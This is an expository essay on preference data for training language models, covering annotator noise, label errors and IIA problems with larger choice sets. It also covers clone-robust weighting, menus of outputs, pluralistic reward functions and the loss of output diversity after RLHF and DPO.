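*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotations do not reflect preferences at all. In PRISM, one annotator gave three different scores to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with an offer of help. The scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

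The researchers looked for pairs of near-identical items rated by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM result looks much worse when calculated per annotator, with the median annotator inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. For both this figure and the overall rate to hold, the more consistent annotators must have supplied most of the pairs, which suggests that many individual rates are based on very few of them. The 36% in PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of prompts and includes ratings that ought to differ, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the pairs. For the three pairs whose prompts meant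 the same thing, 29% of the responses differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is good evidence that wording affects ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave different ratings to identical replies. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion. They selected these cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the cases don't show how common such changes are.

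In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency. The filter may instead favour harsh raters, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point gap. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

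These findings show that ratings of single items are noisy and depend on wording. Comparisons might be steadier, since an annotator in a generous mood who adds 20 points to every rating still prefers the same answer.

Two recent studies repeated comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question they had asked in the past, one written with access to personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better.

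Participants could also answer "about the same", so the other 32% were not all reversals. The researchers had chosen pairs with large differences, and judgments of more typical pairs may be less stable. With so few participants, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study of a different kind of choice. Their 404 participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

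This measure differs from the one in the chatbot study. If someone departs from her usual answer to a question 20% of the time, two of her answers to it picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So the hardest kidney choices were roughly as unstable as the comparisons of chatbot answers.

Some of the instability was not random. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and rely on fewer facts about the patients. Averaging their early and late answers would mix two different ways of deciding.

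### Swapped choices and wrong labels

Annotators may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times for each person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When she was shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate.

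Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. But the swap came after the choice, so missing it is weak evidence that the original label was wrong. An annotator who chose carefully and then trusted the page would also miss the swap, especially since the page didn't show both responses. Some participants who hadn't reported a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

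Wu tested how much wrong labels matter by flipping some of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and training reward models on it. The average score gap between winners and losers halved with 16% of the labels wrong in a small model and with 33% wrong in a larger one. Accuracy, the usual check, is how often the reward model puts a pair in the right order. It barely changed, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels wrong.

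The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped by mistake. A keeps 45 of its 60 votes and gains 10 of B's 40, ending with 55. A still wins, but the score gap falls by about half, from 0.405 to 0.201. Halving every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy.

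Errors do more damage when they cluster in close comparisons than when they cluster in clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences reversed, compared with 23% when he flipped the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu chose these error rates for the experiment rather than measuring them in annotators.

A developer can average out random labeling mistakes by hiring more annotators, but more comparisons of single images would never reveal which annotators want variety across a set. The variety-seekers in the two-image example answer every comparison honestly, so ignoring their preferences over sets would not produce label errors.

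### An experiment that could isolate neglect of the set

A study of language models shows how to separate noise from a lasting conflict between answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of someone's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two options. If a model answers $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both flights have the same price, its answer to the second kind of question should be $50.

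Ford and colleagues repeated each question and averaged the answers, which reduces noise but doesn't remove any lasting conflict. They found large, persistent conflicts across six models, particularly between the two kinds of question.

A similar experiment with people could use images for a careers page that has room for two. Each participant would compare single images, then choose between ready-made pairs. In other trials, she would pick a second image to go with one already on the page. She would repeat every task a week later, with the images in a new order. The researchers would fit scores to her comparisons of single images, then add the two scores in each pair to see which pairs had the higher totals.

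The results might look like this:

| Comparison (all figures invented) | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Joint choices, repeated a week later | 75% |
| Pairs implied by single comparisons, repeated a week later | 75% |
| Joint choices against implied pairs, for the careers page | 55% |
| Joint choices against implied pairs, for unrelated outputs | 70% |

Joint choices conflict with the implied pairs 45% of the time. They also conflict with each other 25% of the time, so only the 20-point difference needs explaining.

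The benchmark would be different if the two methods were not equally noisy. Suppose joint choices agree with themselves at rate a, and implied pairs at rate b. If the noise is independent and affects every choice equally, two methods that measure the same preference should agree at a rate m, where

(2m − 1)² = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With a at 75% and b at only 65%, m is about 69%, which leaves 14 points to explain instead of 20.

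Some of the gap could still come from the format, since two pairs take longer to look at than two images. The last row therefore uses outputs that shouldn't affect each other, such as a birthday poem and a packing list. The gap there is 5 points, which would be an estimate of the effect of format. The other 15 points would reflect how the images combine, which single comparisons can't capture.

The task with one image already on the page would test whether developers could keep asking for one judgement at a time and show annotators the rest of the set. This could work if people's picks in that task lead to the same pairs as their joint choices. If the picks match the single comparisons instead, people are ignoring the first image, as many of Ellis and Freeman's shoppers seem to have ignored their other basket.

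Ellis and Freeman classified each participant separately. Doing so would be useful here too, because even with an average of 55%, a minority could care a great deal about combinations. They also point out that their method takes the division into separate decisions as given, and that division may be less obvious outside the laboratory. An annotator might treat five ideas in one chatbot answer as a single output or as a set of five.

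Joint choices could also be mistaken, as they seem to have been for snacks eaten a week apart. To test this, the researchers would finally have participants use the images. They would randomly give each person either the pair she chose jointly or the pair her single comparisons implied, and ask a month later whether she wanted to change it. Random assignment matters because, as with the audio tracks, the people who choose repetition may also be those who enjoy it.

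If the answers were independent, the main comparison would need about 90 judgements of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 55%. Detecting the 5-point effect of format would take about 1,250 of each. Both numbers would be higher in practice because answers from the same person are not independent.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) already provides suitable text outputs. The researchers had each of many language models write 50 responses to every open-ended query, and sorted the responses to each query into 15 groups to get a varied selection. They then collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of single responses. Another team could ask new annotators to choose sets from the same responses, although annotators would not have been randomly assigned to judge single responses or sets.

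## Choosing one output from several

If a user wants one logo from a menu of four, and looking through them takes her no effort, the menu is worth as much to her as its best logo. Her ranking of individual logos then determines which of two menus she should prefer. Pairwise comparisons should therefore work well here, but the usual way of fitting scores handles near-identical options badly. The best menu for a whole population also depends on who likes which option, and a single score per option doesn't include that information.

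### Dogs, cats and felines

The Bradley–Terry model covers choices between two options. For larger choices, developers can use an extension called multinomial logit:

P(A chosen from a set) = exp(r(A)) / (the sum of exp(r) over every option in the set).

Under this formula, the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B is exp(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is in the set. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that adding a third option doesn't change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other.

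*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" get equal scores and each wins half the time. If "feline" joins the list with the same score, the formula gives each word a third of the choices. But the half who prefer dogs should still choose "dog", while the cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline", a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" should therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA rules out.

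Almost any text has equivalents of this kind, because people can reword a sentence without changing what it says.

### How the less popular answer can win

Suppose 60% of people like only type 1 messages and 40% like only type 2. Everyone chooses from the same three messages, two of type 1 and one of type 2. The 60% split evenly between the two type 1 messages, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Scores that match these shares put the type 2 message ahead by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288, although most people like it least. If people instead compared one message of each type, 60% would choose type 1, and it would get the higher score.

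Xu and colleagues simulated this population, drawing the options from a reference policy that produced type 1 messages 80% of the time. The trained policy consistently produced type 1 messages when annotators had chosen between two options, but type 2 when they had chosen from larger sets. This happened both with a separate reward model and with DPO.

Under their formula, the ranking reverses and Type 1 gets the lower score if its share of the choices is smaller than its average share of the options. Both shares count only sets that contain both types. In a mixed pair, Type 1 is always half of the options, so any majority of the choices gives it the higher score. With this reference policy, its average share of the options is 60% for sets of three, which equals its share of the choices, and 66% for sets of four. A reference policy that produces mostly popular messages therefore makes the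 problem worse, because those messages take votes from each other.

The simulated policies came to produce only type 2 messages partly because the KL penalty became relatively weaker as the dataset grew. But even with β fixed at 0.1, a lead of 0.288 would raise the share of type 2 messages from 20% to about 82%.

Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using the single question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who looked for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. They chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many answers they saw.

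When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model agreed with about 70% of the choices in a separate test. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it agreed with fewer than half. The three informative GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so each got about 23% of the choices, while the concise GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The researchers chose this mixture to produce the failure, so the experiment shows that it can happen in a real neural network but not how often.

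Changing the learning rule can cause a similar failure even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning fits the policy's own probabilities to the votes, without a separate reward. If 60% of voters prefer a type 1 message to a type 2 message, the policy learns to make each type 1 message 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 message. With ten possible messages of each type, type 1 gets 60% of the total probability, as it should. But with ten type 1 messages and 100 type 2 messages, type 1 gets only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Sequence likelihood calibration, another method, fails in a similar way as the number of type 2 messages grows.

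Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express, and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand. The longer idea has many more possible wordings, so the policy would mostly express that idea. DPO avoids this error when it learns from pairs because it measures each message's probability relative to the reference policy, which already spreads its probability over the many wordings.

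The standard combination of pairwise comparisons and a reward model is therefore less affected than these alternatives. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. This conversion doesn't help in the example with three messages. Pairing each chosen message with the two rejected ones gives type 2 the same lead of 0.288, because a person who picks one type 1 message doesn't record that she also prefers the other one to type 2. A full ranking includes that preference, so InstructGPT's conversion of rankings into pairs would give the correct 60–40 result.

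### Near-copies in a dataset of pairs

Even when people compare only two outputs at a time, the fitted scores can depend on which other outputs are in the dataset. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF produced option B almost every time when the only alternative was R, which a minority preferred. When a third option, G, was added, RLHF produced R almost every time. The paper instead proposes a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over outputs that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. The maximal lottery kept B at close to 100% in both cases.

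RLHF reversed its choice because it ranks outputs by their average win rates, or Borda scores, and adding an output changes what the others are compared with. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of an existing output can substantially change the fitted scores, even though the copy adds almost no information about what people want.

Suppose a dataset has three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Annotators prefer art to romance by 60 to 40 and romance to food by 75 to 25, and they split evenly between art and food. The developers then add a second romance description, which annotators find as good as the first.

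| Description | Average win rate with three descriptions | Average win rate after adding the near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Art | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Food | 37.5% | 33.3% |

Art overtakes romance because it has gained an opponent that it usually beats. Nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each output by how unusual it is. They represent every possible output as a point in a space where similar outputs lie close together. An output's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other output in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights. In the example, the two romance descriptions would roughly split the weight that one had before, so romance would stay ahead.

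In practice, adding a near-copy of an output slightly changes the combined weight of the two. In one of the paper's illustrations, three outputs sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. After the researchers add a near-copy of that output, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The total gets closer to 0.375 as the copy moves closer to the original.

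To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. Weighted training gave roughly the same rewards both times. The researchers don't claim to know how common such near-copies are in real datasets.

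The method also needs a good measure of similarity. In their survey of social choice and AI alignment, Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen way of representing outputs and measuring distance. If that measure places a correct recipe close to one with a dangerous mistake, the two will share a weight even though the difference matters to the cook.

Weighting keeps repetition in the training data from distorting the scores, but training still rewards the policy for each output separately, so the policy can still produce a set of outputs that are all romance.

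### Rankings and choices from larger menus

Annotators who rank several outputs provide more information than those who compare two. Suppose everyone in the three-message example ranks all three messages. Developers can fit these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain. Type 1 now leads by ln 2 = 0.693, whereas type 2 led when people chose only their favourite. The second places change the result, because people who like type 1 rank both type 1 messages above the type 2 message.

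In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) introduce Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, which trains policies directly on people's choices among several outputs. Annotators pick the best output from a set or rank the best few. Developers then choose a statistical model of how people make such choices and adjust the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With two options and the Bradley–Terry model, the method reduces to DPO.

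Tang and Feng tested two models of choice, one of which was multinomial logit. The other assumes that the outputs have a central ranking, and that a person's own ranking is less likely the further it is from the central one. They report that their method consistently outperformed competing ones on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including on two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

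Larger sets can also reduce the number of queries that developers need. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) prove this in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* for an algorithm that asks people to rank the options whose rewards it is most uncertain about. Their upper limit on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of options per query, so showing eight options instead of two would roughly halve it. But the proof assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which has the IIA property. If many of the options are near-copies, this assumption may fail, and a developer might just become more confident in the wrong scores.

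Tang and Feng's framework is more flexible, but it still requires each option to affect choices only through its own reward. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" all have the same reward, the model has no information showing that "cat" and "feline" mean the same thing.

Picking one output from three or more, like ranking InstructGPT's outputs, compares the outputs but doesn't evaluate the set as a whole. If someone picks A from {A, B, C, D}, we can't tell whether she would have preferred a set with E instead of D. If the four outputs are near-identical logos, her choice doesn't record whether she disliked the repetition.

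Some products collect a limited judgement of the whole set of outputs. Xu and colleagues describe systems that suggest several replies to a customer service worker, who sends one or writes her own. When she writes her own, she rejects the whole set, though perhaps only because every reply was poor.

### A menu judged by each user's favourite

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies menus of outputs for users with different tastes. A policy produces a menu of k outputs, and the user picks her favourite. The menu succeeds if she likes that output at least as much as a single output from a rival policy. Each menu is therefore judged by the user's favourite item, which may differ between users.

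Start with a rival that uses the same policy. The policy produces k outputs for the menu and one more for the rival, all independently. Since all k + 1 outputs come from the same distribution, none is more likely than another to be the user's favourite. The rival's output is the sole favourite at most one time in k + 1, so the menu matches or beats it with probability at least

1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

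With four outputs, the probability is at least 80%. If the rival also gets ℓ independent outputs, the same reasoning gives k/(k + ℓ), so with four outputs each and no ties, each side has a 50% chance of winning.

Cai and Zheng count a comparison as a success for the menu when the rival's output is identical to the menu's best item. A policy that always gives the same answer therefore succeeds 100% of the time against itself, although a menu of four copies of that answer is no better than one copy. This rule makes sense for testing whether a rival could offer the user anything better, but the success rate doesn't measure how much the user gains from seeing more outputs.

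A policy that beats a copy of itself may still lose to other policies. Cai and Zheng's main result is that, for every k, there is a policy whose k independent outputs match or beat any rival's single output at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

The proof uses a game. For a menu of four outputs, the game has five players, who each choose a policy and produce one output from it. A player wins if a random user strictly prefers that player's output to the other four. The game has an equilibrium in which all five players use the same policy, so each wins at most one time in five. No player can do better at an equilibrium by switching policies, so a rival facing four outputs from the equilibrium policy also wins at most one time in five.

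No method can guarantee more than this in general. Suppose there are a million possible outputs and every ranking of them is equally common among users. A menu of four contains the rival's output only four times in a million. When it doesn't, the user prefers the rival's output to all four exactly one time in five, however the developer chose the menu.

### Why later items add less

The guarantee rises by less with each added output, from 50% with one to 67% with two, 75% with three and 80% with four. Cai and Zheng use submodularity, the property that adding an item to a menu never helps more than adding the same item to part of that menu. A new logo helps only the users who prefer it to everything already on the menu, and there are fewer of those users as the menu grows.

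When a user picks one output from a menu, the value an item adds depends on what else is on the menu. A second copy of output A adds nothing, while output B may add a lot if some users dislike A. Summing the items' separate values misses this because it credits each item with the same amount whatever else is present. Diminishing gains, where an item adds less when more items are already present, are a reasonable assumption for menus but not for bundles whose items improve each other.

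### What a policy loses by repeating itself

The best policy for producing a single output can still produce a poor set of outputs for users to choose from. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. If a majority prefers A to every alternative, the ideal NLHF policy always produces A. But if only 51% of users prefer A to B, a rival that offers B is still preferred by the other 49%, however many copies of A the NLHF policy produces. Cai and Zheng prove that in some cases like this, extra outputs never raise the policy's guaranteed win rate more than slightly above one half.

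The earlier example, in which 60% of users want A and 40% want B, shows how this applies to RLHF. The table gives the share of users who find their favourite, assuming the policy produces each output independently.

| Policy | Chance of A per output | Find their favourite in one output | Find their favourite in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| RLHF at β = 0.1, from an even reference policy | 98% | 60% | 63% |
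| RLHF at β = 1, from an even reference policy | 60% | 52% | 93% |
| Equilibrium of the five-player game | 53% | 51% | 94% |

Always producing A is best for users who see one output and worst for users who see four, so a developer needs to know how many outputs people will see before deciding how much variety to train for. Cai and Zheng's guarantees show the same trade-off. A policy that guarantees 80% when users see four outputs may guarantee only 20% when they see one, although it may do much better in a particular case, as it does here.

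A policy that generated its outputs jointly could put both A and B on every menu and satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng show that joint generation doesn't improve the guarantee for the hardest populations, but it clearly helps in easy cases like this one. They prefer independent outputs because developers could keep their existing training methods and generate the outputs in parallel.

These results describe ideal policies, and no general theorem guarantees that training models against copies of themselves will reach the equilibrium for menus of two or more. The theory also assumes that users always find their favourite, which may not hold for someone comparing four long reports. Cai and Zheng suggest that another model could predict and pick the user's favourite, but the menu's usefulness would then depend on how accurate the prediction is.

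### Several reward functions instead of one

A developer needs to know that both camps exist to build a menu that serves them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions, each with a weight. These functions are *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first output equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60–40 example, one function that prefers A could have a weight of 0.6 and another that prefers B a weight of 0.4.

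Developers then train a separate policy on each function. They can show a user one output from every policy, choose the policy that suits her, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. With the first method, the user would always see both A and B.

Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard, even for a single prompt. An approximately calibrated one can be small, because the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will accept. The researchers build the collection one function at a time, training the first to match the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain. They adjust the weights after each addition.

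They tested this on four datasets in which each pair had several judgements.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average judgements per pair | Average share choosing the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four datasets, two to four reward functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The functions also ranked new answers differently from one another. They were most alike on Reddit TL;DR, where annotators agreed most.

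The comparison favours the method by treating a single reward function as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring output, which gives a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function can express a 60–40 split as a score gap of 0.405. The main advantage of several functions is that each can train a policy with a different point of view. The tests measured vote shares and rankings, not whether people preferred the resulting menus. In PersonalLLM, the judgements came from models' scores, not people.

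Matching the votes on every pair also doesn't guarantee that the functions represent the real groups of users. For example, two populations might choose among outputs A, B and C. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In the second, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so two reward functions with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A are perfectly calibrated for either one. A menu of each function's top-ranked output would contain A and C. Everyone in the first population would find their favourite on it, but a third of the second would not, because their favourite is B.

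Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't infer from pairwise vote shares what people would choose from larger sets, and would have to ask for rankings or favourites. Asking people to pick the best of three would distinguish these two populations, since nobody in the first would pick B.

Recording two comparisons from the same person would work too. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only a third of those who prefer A to B do. The later survey by Halpern and colleagues describes general results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator, or choices from sets of three, are enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population.

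## Loss of variety after training on preferences

If the arithmetic for two images also holds in real training, a model trained on preferences should give more repetitive answers than the model it started from. Most researchers who have compared models before and after training find this, but it is harder to show that pairwise labels are the cause.

Developers often choose between finished models by giving two of them the same prompts and counting how often annotators prefer each one's output. This method can also favor models with less variety. Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2023) proved in *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* that for any model with varied answers, some model that always gives the same answer to a prompt will win at least as many of these comparisons on average. As with expected reward in the two-image example, this is because a mixture of outputs can't do better than the best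 of them.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer 1 and one third prefer answer 2. One model produces the answers in those proportions, and another always produces answer 1. When people compare the two models' outputs, the answers are the same two thirds of the time, and the votes split evenly. The rest of the time, the fixed model wins two votes in three. It therefore wins about 56% of votes overall, even though it never gives a third of people the answer they prefer. In a purely theoretical paper, Arumugam and colleagues propose scoring a model by the probability it assigned to the answer the annotator chose, which penalises the fixed model heavily whenever someone picks answer 2.

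In early experiments, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023), according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, reduced variety less than RLHF did, according to the summary in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024).

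### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether this still held for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. Olmo 3's Think models reason at length before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly.

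| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO on preference pairs | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety for both types of model, before either had learned from any comparisons. The Think models probably lost more because they were trained on about 2.3 million examples from only two other models. Instruct training started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety by using examples from more sources. DPO then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, because Instruct had more left.

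The DPO pairs also came from automatic methods, including judgements by GPT models. The 23% loss therefore shows that training on pairs can reduce the variety of a model's outputs, but it isn't direct evidence about human annotators.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence when they asked the 70-billion-parameter models from Tulu 3, another open family, to continue poems. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, the base model scored 45.4%, the fine-tuned model 20.8% and the model after DPO 10.8%. Fine-tuning caused the larger drop, but DPO removed about half of the remaining variety.

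*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's outputs less or more varied than the data it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. To isolate the effect of preference labels, a developer therefore has to compare the final model with the fine-tuned model it started from. A comparison with the base model would also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

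### Four causes and how to separate them

Preference training could reduce variety in at least four ways.

| Cause | Example | A test that could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias toward typical text | Annotators prefer the more familiar of two equally good jokes | Match outputs for quality and compare familiar ones with unusual ones |
| Averaging over people | 60% want A and 40% want B, but one score has to serve everyone | Train a separate model for each group |
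| Concentration by the optimiser | A small lead in score becomes nearly all of the outputs | Keep the labels and change the training method |
| Neglect of the set | People want A and B together, but annotators judge only single outputs | Have the same annotators compare sets |

Some of these causes have little effect on variety by themselves. In the earlier 60–40 example, answer B almost disappeared only when a small β magnified the majority's lead.

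Ignoring the set as a whole doesn't necessarily reduce variety either, since outputs with equal scores keep their relative proportions. But it leaves out a reward for mixed sets, which would help counteract the other three causes.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the KL penalty causes the loss of variety by making models overweight majority opinions. The penalty keeps outputs both varied and close to the reference policy's, and a single coefficient, β, sets the strength of both effects. When the researchers gave each effect its own weight, their models produced more varied text and expressed a wider range of views. They changed how the model learns from preferences without collecting new ones, so this result is evidence that the optimiser contributes to the loss of variety.

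### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of variety to the preference labels. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators judge text the same way, even a perfect reward model would learn to favour conventional answers.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated single responses for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of how typical each response was, they used the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gave to its words. They then fitted the formula

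reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the response).

A positive α means that people prefer typical text when quality is equal. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Of two responses with the same correctness rating, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, in which case α would partly reflect real quality. People rated each response separately, so the pattern isn't limited to pairwise comparisons.

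With this reward, the ideal policy for equally good responses is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β).

An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common. Suppose the base model tells joke A 60% of the time and joke B 40%, and both are equally funny. With α = 0.57, the share of joke A rises to 65% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 0.1.

But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For jokes of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.57/100 = 0.0057 in the formula. Even at β = 0.1, this raises joke A's share only from 60% to 61%.

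The bias could still strongly favour a more familiar style. If one joke's log-probability is 0.3 higher at every token, the same α multiplies its odds by about 5.5 at β = 0.1. So the ratings are good evidence that people favour typical text, but they don't show how much of the lost variety this preference explains. To measure that, someone would have to remove the bias from the labels, train another model and see how much variety returned.

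### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also found that trained models can still produce much of the missing variety. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, for example, instead of one joke. They reason that a model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but a typical range of jokes when asked for a distribution.

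This produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much measured variety across poems, stories and jokes as asking for one answer at a time. On the Tulu model trained with DPO, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety on poems. Another AI model judged the poems to be of similar quality.

People noticed the difference too. For each kind of writing, 30 annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

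| | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, an ordinary list provided nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. When researchers asked GPT-4o for up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered about 93% of the possible answers, and verbalized sampling covered about 87%. With a small Llama model, verbalized sampling did slightly better.

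A model writing a list can take its earlier answers into account, which it can't do when it generates each answer independently. Annotators can also penalise repetition within a single output, as with InstructGPT's lists. Either could explain why lists are more varied, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations from the one they propose.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training is over. The one change they tried, turning off the Think models' reasoning, made many answers less accurate but no more varied. People can change how they use a model in many other ways, so this finding doesn't contradict the results with lists.

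### How similar the answers are

*Verbalized Sampling* mostly covers standard writing tasks and questions with many correct answers. *Artificial Hivemind* drew its prompts from real chatbot conversations. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify 26,070 open-ended queries, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and tested models on 100 of them.

To measure similarity, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity close to 0. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform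 Yourself."

A score of 0.8 is less striking than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different queries, because any two sensible answers to one query will share a topic and some vocabulary. *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, made up of pairs of model answers from the original study that answered the same query with different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some extra repetition remains under the stricter test.

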